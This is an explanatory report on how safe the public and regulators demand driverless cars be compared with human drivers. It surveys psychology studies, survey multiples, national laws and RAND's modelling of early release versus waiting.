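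The evidence for omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, is better for moral judgments than for decisions. In a well-known story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Ten of 33 participants thought that recommending it was worse and none thought that silence was worse, though most saw no difference. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, by Jamison, Yay and Feldman, replicated the effect on morality and blame. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77 and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions. Omission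 bias is therefore more likely to influence how people judge a regulator after a crash than whether the regulator grants the permit.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, could eventually protect driverless cars. Baron and Ritov report that people preferred to let things change when keeping them the same required an action. Once a driverless fleet is part of ordinary life, suspending it would be the action, and whoever ordered the suspension would have to answer for the extra deaths caused by human drivers. This protection may be weak, though, because those deaths would be statistical.

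### Who gets the blame for a crash?

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian. In most versions, a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other ready to step in. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed whichever had erred, and did so about equally in both cases. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in each of the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper stories, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The last figure is probably the best guide to how the public would respond.

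Participants judged the machine leniently only when a human shared the blame. The table shows the second study's average ratings of the machine or its maker in versions where the vehicle did not swerve to avoid the pedestrian.

| Who controlled the car | Blame placed on the machine |
|---|---|
| A machine alone | 75.6 |
| A machine, with a human monitoring it | 59.5 |
| A human, with a machine monitoring | 48.5 |

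Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars, because attention goes to the driver. For example, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, press coverage focused on the distracted backup driver. A driverless taxi has no backup driver, so its company cannot expect the same reduction in blame.

People also judge humans and machines fairly similarly when a crash is unavoidable. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people virtual-reality scenes in which a car had to veer toward one group or another, and ran a further study with simplified animations. Participants mostly wanted human drivers and self-driving cars to act the same way, but they had a stronger preference for the self-driving car to minimize harm. In some other experiments, people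 rated a machine's choice as less justifiable than the same choice by a human driver. Such dilemmas are rare on real roads, and they leave out the avoidable crashes that cause the most trouble for companies.

### How much does a death count?

Governments have to compare total deaths, whereas blame concerns a single crash. In *Death by automation*, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020) had about 410 people in The Hague and Delft choose between transport policies for 2045. Each policy specified the yearly deaths from ordinary cars, from technical failures of automated cars, and from deliberate misuse such as hacking, along with a cut in travel time. The researchers inferred from these choices how much each kind of death mattered to people, rather than asking them directly.

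One group first read that ordinary cars currently kill 600 people a year in the Netherlands and automated cars kill none. Their choices fit this measure of a policy's human cost:

C + 1.54F + 2.22M

A death from a software bug counted about one and a half times as much as a death caused by an ordinary car. An earlier Dutch study by Overakker put the weights at about 4 for bugs and 5.5 for hacking, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

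Even a weight of 4 would not be enough to reject the machines in the earlier example, which cut deaths from 40,000 to 8,000. The 8,000 deaths would count as 12,320 at a weight of 1.54 and 32,000 at a weight of 4. At the airbag experiment's weight of over 100, they would count as more than 800,000, and no plausible car would be acceptable. The Dutch respondents were clearly making a different kind of judgment. They were also willing to trade lives for convenience, since the same model implies that a 10% cut in travel time made up for roughly 35 extra ordinary deaths a year. The choices were hypothetical, however, and people might be less willing to accept real deaths.

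Huang and colleagues suspected that automated deaths weighed more partly because they were so rare. To test this, they gave the other group an expert's forecast in which automated cars already caused some deaths. The weight on technical failures fell to 1.12, not significantly different from 1, and the weight on misuse fell to 1.71. About 41% of this group said they had ignored the forecast. Among the rest, the weights clearly fell as the forecast number of automated deaths rose. If this holds outside the experiment, the first deaths caused by a new technology will damage its reputation most.

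People may also doubt that the machine is as safe as its makers claim. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car. Both had the average safety record of all human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable. Lower trust in its driving accounted for the difference, and greater fear or dread did not. In a further study, both trust and negative feeling helped explain why people were less willing to ride in one. (The same research found that people implicitly wanted such cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers.)

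The trust result is a little ambiguous. Liu and colleagues told participants that the two were equally safe, but those who said they trusted the car's driving less may not have believed it. If so, they were judging the car to be riskier rather than holding it to a harsher standard.

### Accidents as signals

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the Rokia experiment, offered a way to understand that pessimism in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He argued that how much an accident alarms people depends on what it seems to reveal about future risk as well as on how many people it kills. A train wreck can kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause an uproar because people take it as a sign that worse is coming. Liu and colleagues note that people tend to see technologies that are new, hard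 to control or potentially catastrophic as riskier and less acceptable.

A simple calculation shows why one crash can reasonably change people's minds. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that a new driverless car is five times as safe as human drivers, and a 10% chance that it is five times as dangerous. Its fleet has driven a distance over which human drivers would cause 0.1 deaths on average. The probability of a fatal crash by then is about 2% if the car is safe and 39% if it is dangerous. If a fatal crash happens, the probability that the car is dangerous rises from 10% to

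(0.1 × 0.39) ÷ (0.1 × 0.39 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 68%.

An ordinary fatal crash has no such effect, because people already know roughly how dangerous human drivers are. For the same reason, the effect should fade as the fleet's record grows. Once the machines have caused 20 deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have caused 100, people learn almost nothing new from another death.

Shared software makes a crash even more informative. If a driverless car hits a child because of a software fault, every car with that software may have the same fault, whereas a drunk driver hitting a child is no sign that other drivers have become more dangerous. That is why NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation covered thousands of cars. The kind of failure should also matter a great deal. A crash that no driver could have avoided reveals little about the car, but driving into a stationary fire truck in daylight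 suggests that its makers have missed something basic.

Signals can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch respondents gave automated deaths extra weight even when they had nothing new to learn from them. They knew each policy's death toll in advance. The low starting number probably accounts for some of the extra weight, and plain dislike of the idea may account for some too.

### Comparing the explanations

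The evidence is strongest for omission bias in moral judgment and for the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues found this loss of confidence in two different tasks and repeated one experiment with over 1,000 people, but their algorithms only made forecasts and harmed nobody. Omission bias has held up in a replication, though its effect on actual decisions is disputed. Betrayal aversion has the most dramatic results but the narrowest support, mostly from one pair of researchers and from choices about products whose only purpose is protection.

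Slovic's account has less direct experimental support here, but it is probably the most useful for predicting how people will react to an AI failure. It fits the heavy weight people give to the first few deaths and the finding that trust mattered more than dread. It also predicts that a company can recover from a crash if it shows convincingly that the cause was unusual or that it has fixed the fault. Betrayal aversion gives less reason to expect such a recovery, since most people refused the airbag even though they could see that its total risk was low.

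None of these explanations depends on an identified victim. The deaths in the airbag and vaccine experiments were only probabilities, the Dutch deaths were annual totals, and the pedestrians in the blame studies had no names. People only need to know that the machine caused the harm. A company that kept victims' names out of the news would still face most of these reactions when it published its crash figures.

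## How much safer than humans do people and laws say machines must be?

In surveys that produce a number, people typically want driverless cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers. Laws require much less. Laws that mention human drivers usually require a machine to match either the average driver or a careful one, who has perhaps a third fewer crashes than average. The survey figures are less reliable than they look, because the questions are hypothetical and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask them.

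### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*. According to Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* (2018), half of them judged risks from human drivers and half judged risks from driverless cars, so nobody compared the two directly. A typical question gave a death rate, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents could choose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two as acceptance.

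Acceptance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the risk fell tenfold, so the researchers fitted it to the logarithm of the risk. Let A be the share of people who accept a risk, and R the yearly chance of dying from it. Liu and colleagues give the fitted lines in their 2020 research:

Human drivers: A = −0.535 − 0.079 ln R

Driverless cars: A = −0.539 − 0.072 ln R

When R is 2.1 in a million, the first line gives 50% acceptance and the second about 40%. R has to fall to about 0.5 in a million for half of the people to accept driverless cars. The multiple is therefore 2.1 ÷ 0.5, or a little over 4.

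At the same risk, then, the gap in acceptance was about ten percentage points. It turns into a large multiple because the lines relating acceptance to risk are so flat. Cutting the risk of a driverless car to a tenth raises acceptance by only about 17 percentage points. Many people have little feeling for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If they answer both questions the same way, the lines get flatter and the multiple gets larger, without anyone disliking driverless cars more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trouble with small numbers may have affected their results.

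The multiple also depends on what share of the public a government wants to satisfy. For the risk of death, the table gives multiples from the Tianjin survey and from a repeat of it with 549 people in South Korea.

| Share of people accepting the risk | Multiple in China | Multiple in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.7 |

For injuries the demands were lower, averaging 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

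Liu and colleagues also tested the multiple directly by telling 120 South Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average human driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as an earlier group had accepted the risk of an ordinary taxi, though they felt more fear. That fits a threshold near five, but the researchers didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which people might have accepted just as readily.

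The Tianjin survey also produced a much stricter figure, that driverless cars would be "broadly acceptable" at around a hundredth of today's road risk. This figure deserves less weight because the survey's answers, taken literally, would also rule out the cars people already use. Half of the respondents accepted driverless cars only at 0.5 deaths per million people a year, about 1/350 of the worldwide rate, but half accepted human driving only at 2.1 deaths per million, about 1/90 of China's actual rate. In South Korea, half accepted human driving at about one eighth of the actual rate. Respondents in the two countries agreed fairly well on how machines should compare with people but not on how safe roads should be, so the comparison between machines and people is the better guide.

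Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, found a mistake in the Tianjin questionnaire. It gave the American road death rate as 1.7 per billion vehicle-kilometers, about a quarter of the official rate, which may have made respondents stricter. He also noticed that the survey had no category for a car twice as safe as human drivers, which falls between "unacceptable" (no safer than humans) and "tolerable" (four or five times as safe). A new company's first vehicles could easily fall into that gap.

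### The better-than-average effect

In *How safe is safe enough?*, which reports three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it themselves. In the first study, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel answered with a slider. About half of them imagined a self-driving Uber or Lyft, and the slider ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer than average, a safety multiple of 1.1.

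The others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. When the driver avoided 75% or 90% of accidents, more people would ride with the human than in an equally safe self-driving car. At 10%, slightly more would ride in the car, possibly because the sample included some self-driving enthusiasts. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, but only one would have ridden with a human that bad.

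Participants also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than average. Psychologists call people's tendency to think they do better than most others on many tasks the better-than-average effect. This matters because somebody who believes he is three times as safe as the average driver has no safety reason to hand over to a machine that is only twice as safe.

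Some of these people may be right. If nine drivers out of ten have one crash in a decade and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine out of ten drivers are twice as safe as average. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rankings, because only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. In the second study, with 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

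Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, got a similar result from an online sample of American drivers. Of his 504 respondents, 81% put themselves in the safer half. Most said self-driving cars would have to be safer than they thought they were themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. For public roads, the median respondent wanted a car about nine percentile points above their own ranking. Goodall doubts that regulators can use such answers as a guide. Many people chose a car between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and because many drivers never crash, a car at the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

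In their third study, with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues tested whether an inflated self-image causes people's high demands of self-driving cars. They explained the better-than-average effect to half of the participants, using driving as one of the examples. This lowered people's average ranking of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and also lowered the standard they set for a human driver. But it made no clear difference to the standard they set for a self-driving car. Across the whole study, people wanted the car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and the human to be safer than 68%.

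Self-image probably isn't the main reason people demand so much safety from machines. In the earlier studies, people who rated themselves highly did demand a safer car, but that may be because some people give higher ratings on every question.

Making people think worse of other drivers may not help much either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analyzed a Pew survey of 5,410 Americans from August 2024, when about half the public thought driving in their area had become less safe over five years. After adjusting for general attitudes to AI, they found that people who saw more problems on local roads were very slightly more likely to say that AI would drive better than a person (+0.037 on a four-point scale). But these people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which nearly cancelled out that effect (−0.025).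 A single survey taken at one time can't establish causation, but this one suggests that the industry shouldn't expect to gain much support by campaigning on the faults of human drivers.

In British research, the firm DG Cities also found that telling people about the safety features of automated vehicles won more support than telling them about human error, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

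### What people say and what they do

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from what people already do. As Liu and colleagues describe it, his method assumes that society has found roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than an old one with similar benefits, so driverless cars would have to be at least as safe as human-driven ones, but no safer.

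A 1978 survey by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what level of risk they would accept. That survey and a 2016 follow-up found that the risk of driving would have to be five to eight times lower for people to call it acceptable, though most people who call the current risk unacceptable still drive.

The two methods disagree partly because behavior depends on the choices available. A commuter with no train can't choose a road with an eighth of the risk, so driving to work doesn't prove that she thinks the road is safe enough. Behavior also depends on what people know, and people who put up with a risk they underestimate haven't accepted the true one. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, and the average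 guess was less than half the official figure.

Survey answers have the opposite weakness, because respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety. Someone who asks for a car that eliminates 90% of accidents doesn't have to pay more for it or wait ten years to get it. The Dutch respondents who chose between transport policies did have to weigh deaths against travel time, and they were willing to accept more deaths for a faster journey.

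Behavior doesn't yield a single figure for acceptable risk either. Goodall compared passenger deaths on different kinds of American transport from 2008 to 2017. Deaths per 100 million person-miles were 0.28 for cars, 0.015 for buses, about 0.001 for commercial aircraft and about 20 for motorcycles. Americans use all four, so the risk they "accept" varies by a factor of roughly 20,000. Starr himself thought that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those they don't. Driverless taxis pose risks both to passengers who choose to ride in them and to pedestrians who have made no such choice.

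Goodall's bus figures show why that difference matters. Bus passengers are nearly 20 times as safe as people in cars, but per mile driven, buses are involved in twice as many deaths of people outside the vehicle as cars are. A survey whose only question is "would you ride in it?" leaves those people out.

Sliders also distort answers. The slider in Shariff and colleagues' first study measured the percentage of accidents a car would avoid, so a small movement near the right-hand end could double how many times safer the car had to be, and the far end meant a car that never crashed. Participants could not choose a car less safe than the average driver or describe themselves as worse than average, so careless answers could only push the results upward. The researchers suspected that many people had misread the scale as a ranking of drivers, so they used rankings in the second study, but they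 still explained the question with examples of cars that were "10% safer" and "50% safer".

Averages from such questions therefore support the claim that people want machines to be safer than humans more strongly than they support any exact multiple. They also poorly predict whether people will feel comfortable using the machines. Waymo already reports that its cars are 10 times as safe as human drivers, measured by serious-injury crashes, yet 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Many of them may not know or believe Waymo's figures.

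### Which human should a machine match?

Lawmakers who compare machines with people have to decide which people to use as the standard. Goodall describes an automated car that only matches the average driver as "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used data from an American project that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over three years to estimate what stricter standards would require. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 19% of all driving but 12% of crashes. The ratio of these figures means that a car would have to be about 1.5 times as safe as the average driver to match it.

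| Kind of driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Safety multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | 1 |
| Sober | 2,010 | 1.005 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 1,347 | 1.5 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 | 3 |

These figures include low-speed bumps that did no damage. Counting only sober drivers barely changes the total because drunk driving is a small share of all driving, but alcohol plays a much bigger part in fatal crashes. The last row may reflect when and where parents drive as well as how carefully, but it suggests that ordinary people can reach a multiple of 3 in some circumstances, which is close to what survey respondents ask of machines.

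### What the laws require

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, compared machines with human driving as a whole. It held that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they could be expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Any improvement on human driving would meet this standard, and Shariff and colleagues note that how much safer machines should be remained an open question. The commission was advisory, so its rules were not legally binding.

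Britain uses a more demanding human benchmark. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The second condition could fail even if the first is met. Bonnefon imagines human drivers who cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, and machines that would kill five over the same distance. If people enjoy being driven so much that they travel twice as far, the machines kill ten. The Act doesn't specify whether "better" road safety means fewer total deaths or fewer deaths per mile.

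Section 2 is not yet fully in force. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations. In June 2026 the department published draft principles for consultation that set a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The department argued that nobody had a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay the safety benefits.

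"Careful and competent" is already the legal test of safe driving for humans, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department considers this a higher standard than average driving. If it is roughly equal to the third row of Goodall's table, British law requires a multiple of about 1.5, well below the four or five in the surveys. The public may still accept it, since people in workshops that Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran for the department moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving.

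When British officials authorize a vehicle, they plan to apply the standard to how it drives, much as in a driving test, rather than to its crash rate. Under the draft principles, a vehicle should control itself well, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, interact with other road users and adapt to conditions. The department assumes that vehicles that drive this way will also crash less. The Act requires ministers to check the whole fleet's performance every year.

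A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same words as the British Act. It would require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The phrase is open to interpretation. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, which is closer to an expert than to an ordinary careful motorist.

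The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles goes further than most by suggesting a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing cars, trucks, buses and coaches. Its baseline is therefore average human performance, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can demonstrate comparable safety. Goodall's figures for American death rates and car speeds imply about three deaths per 10 million hours. Any such figure openly allows some deaths. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* warns that laws written as if safety meant no risk would leave developers legally exposed or keep the technology off the road.

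Under a national pilot program that began in November 2023, China's industry ministry and three other ministries approve individual vehicle models for use on specified roads.

American rules mostly do not compare automated vehicles with human drivers. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to certify their own vehicles. According to FOX 4's *Poll*, they must state in writing that the vehicles can obey traffic laws, carry a recording device, comply with federal law and reach a "minimal risk condition" if the automated system fails. California requires permits, and its officials can act on a general judgment about safety. When the state suspended the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023, it called the cars "not safe for the public's operation" without mentioning how safely people drive.

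At the federal level, NHTSA can order a manufacturer to fix any defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, injury or death. A vehicle can have such a defect even if it meets every federal performance standard. In 2021, Goodall found no federal or state rule that barred automated vehicles for exceeding a set crash rate. An automated car ten times as safe as human drivers can therefore still face a recall over how it behaves near a school.

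## Is it a mistake to demand more than parity with humans?

Demanding more than parity can mean more deaths, because people keep crashing while they wait for a better machine. Researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit, estimated that the wait could lead to more than half a million additional deaths in the United States. But a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers is very hard to tell from one that isn't, because the difference takes billions of miles to show up in the death figures. A car that is safer on average can also be more dangerous for some people. These are good reasons to ask for a margin above parity, though not for near perfection.

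### The case for early release

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple way to compare road deaths with and without automated cars. The user chooses how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also chooses whether automated cars make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and how far existing cars can be upgraded. The model calculates how many people would die if these assumptions were right, but does not predict any of them.

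*The Enemy of Good*, a companion report by the same researchers, compared releasing cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Those are safety multiples of about 1.1, 4 and 10, so the middle option is close to what people ask for in surveys. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of the 500 scenarios, and in the long term in every one. Depending on the scenario, waiting led to anywhere from about as many deaths as early release to more than half a million more.

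RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of driving in only 30 years, but save just 580,000 lives by 2070.

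A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people every year, and the automated share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there. The lives saved in a year are

40,000 × (automated share of driving) × (reduction in deaths per mile).

The table uses RAND's adoption times, 40 years for cars released early and 30 years for cars released at 90% safer.

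| Release | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2040 | 821,000 |
| 2020 at 10% safer, never improving | 96,000 |
| 2040 at 90% safer | 432,000 |
| 2025 at 90% safer | 864,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because traffic doesn't grow here, but early release again saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. Most of the benefit depends on the cars improving a great deal after release, which Kalra and Groves expect because the software learns from the miles it drives. But if that learning takes five years longer, the result changes little, because few automated cars are on the road in the early years. The length of the wait matters far more. If developers could reach 90% by 2025 without first selling cars to the public, waiting would save slightly more lives than early release.

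RAND's researchers assumed a long wait because small test fleets gather experience slowly. Waymo's record is some evidence against that assumption. The company reached its reported multiple of 10 with about 3,000 taxis, without anyone selling millions of cars that were 10% safer. But its taxis operate only in selected cities, and a car that could drive anywhere might need much more experience.

In the model, adoption does not depend on the crash record, so a run of terrible crashes in the first year would not stop people buying the cars. Kalra knew this was a problem. She told RAND that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right release point was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect.

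RAND's two totals show how likely a backlash would have to be to change the answer. If early release carried a probability p of a permanent ban that saved nobody, and waiting carried no such risk, the two policies would be equal when

(1 − p) × 1.1 million = 580,000,

which gives p = 47%. So early release could survive quite a large risk of a ban when the alternative is a 20-year delay. Against a five-year delay, even a small risk could tip the balance.

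Waiting for safer cars may not prevent a backlash. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one and 61% would be afraid to. People hold these views despite Waymo's reported safety record, so a regulator can't count on winning them over with cars many times safer than human drivers. Low trust would also slow the early sales that RAND's argument depends on, since few of the Americans surveyed by Shariff and colleagues would ride in a car only 10% safer than average.

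Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to the whole way of counting. They argue that promoters present driverless cars as the only solution to road deaths and so draw attention away from other approaches. RAND's model can allow for safer ordinary cars, but the headline comparison is still between two dates for releasing automated ones. A country that cut deaths by other means in the meantime would lose less by waiting. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was running a driverless-vehicle company, Nuro, at the time, and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

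Kalra had earlier suggested, in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives overall if the cars then improved quickly. She also warned that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as a parity rule required.

### Why parity is hard to prove

All these release rules assume that somebody can measure how safe the car is. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far a car would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. It starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a car exactly that dangerous, the chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.

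To have 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as people, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car at the human rate would achieve it only 5% of the time. That means setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars could do it in about six weeks, but the public would already be sharing the road with them.

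A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A car five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of failing a 275-million-mile test that allowed no deaths. A fairer test would allow up to two deaths over about 580 million miles, and the same car would have an 87% chance of passing it.

Small advantages take much longer to show. The table gives some of Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

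| What the test must show | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries | Miles, counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% safer than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a car 10% safer than humans, the early release point in *The Enemy of Good*, the same formula gives about 51 billion miles. A hundred test cars would need over 2,000 years to drive that far, so a regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have to allow the cars on the road before knowing whether they met it. Detecting a large safety advantage takes far less driving than detecting a small one, which is probably the best practical argument for demanding more than parity.

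*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates of billions of miles rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection is right for very safe cars. For a car 80% safer than humans, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that even a perfect record requires. But the objection hardly affects the figure for a car 20% safer, because that test would involve about a hundred deaths, and it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't use the bell curve. The basic difficulty isn't new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND paper doesn't mention two discussions of the problem in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier.

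Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the earlier record, and so could every change in the roads. Restarting the mileage count with each version would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged and the old miles still count for something. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would also need about 69 weeks to finish the shortest test, and it would have replaced the software many times by then. That calculation assumes that failures happen independently, but one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet before anyone withdrew it, and a good record under the old software would not help predict them.

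If a company counts only the crashes that were its cars' fault, it must compare them with only the crashes that were human drivers' fault. If half of all deaths are somebody else's fault, the baseline falls from 1.09 to about 0.55, and the death-free distance doubles to 550 million miles. A company that compared its at-fault deaths with all deaths in human drivers' crashes would get a multiple twice as high as it should. Counting only at-fault crashes can also hide danger. Robotaxis that brake for no visible reason might get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being at fault. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recommends that a car should beat human drivers on at-fault crashes and on all crashes, counted separately.

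Counting injuries instead of deaths gives an answer much sooner, as the table shows. But deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries, particularly if the rare failures of software are unusually severe. Unreported injuries also make the human baseline uncertain, and the baseline changes over time. Americans had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and at that rate 173 million miles without a death would have been enough. The crash reports that NHTSA publishes do not include the miles driven, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from them alone.

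Developers disagree about how far statistics can show that a car is safe. Some think a car is safe if it crashes less than human drivers over enough miles, regardless of how it works. Others, often engineers with experience of aircraft and similar systems, want to know why the car behaves as it does and what happens when a sensor fails. Understanding the design is useful when the software keeps changing, because it gives some reason to expect the next version to be safe too. But a convincing design can still fail on a real road, so it makes sense to ask for both kinds of evidence.

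### What total deaths leave out

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that driverless cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all cars become driverless and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 are children hit on marked crosswalks in school zones by speeding cars that have run red lights. He guesses that their deaths would overshadow any headline about 30,000 lives saved, and thinks the public would be right to object.

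The example is deliberately extreme and changes several things at once. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and the fault looks easy to fix. The example shows that the total can't be the only thing that matters, but not which of these features matters most or how many lives that feature is worth.

Koopman and Widen treat the features separately, starting with the transfer of risk from one group to another. In another of Koopman's examples, wealthy passengers in robotaxis face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so three times as many would be about 22,500. That is still well below the baseline of 40,000 deaths, and would make the roads nearly 1.8 times as safe on average. Pedestrians would still have good reason to reject the cars, because their risk would triple so that other people could face none.

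Releasing self-driving cars before they are as safe as human drivers would also transfer risk, from future road users to present ones. The people killed in the first years would die partly so that the software could improve, and most of the benefit would go to others. RAND's totals give equal weight to a life saved in 2065 and a life lost in the first year. There is a case for equal weighting, but it doesn't explain why people on the road in the first year should accept the extra danger.

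The second feature is negligent driving. Courts judge a driver on the facts of the crash, and a perfect 40-year record doesn't excuse running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen want the same rule for machines. Even if a fleet halved road deaths, that wouldn't excuse a death it caused by ignoring a traffic signal. Applying this rule wouldn't mean taking the whole fleet off the road, just as convicting one drunk driver doesn't mean banning cars.

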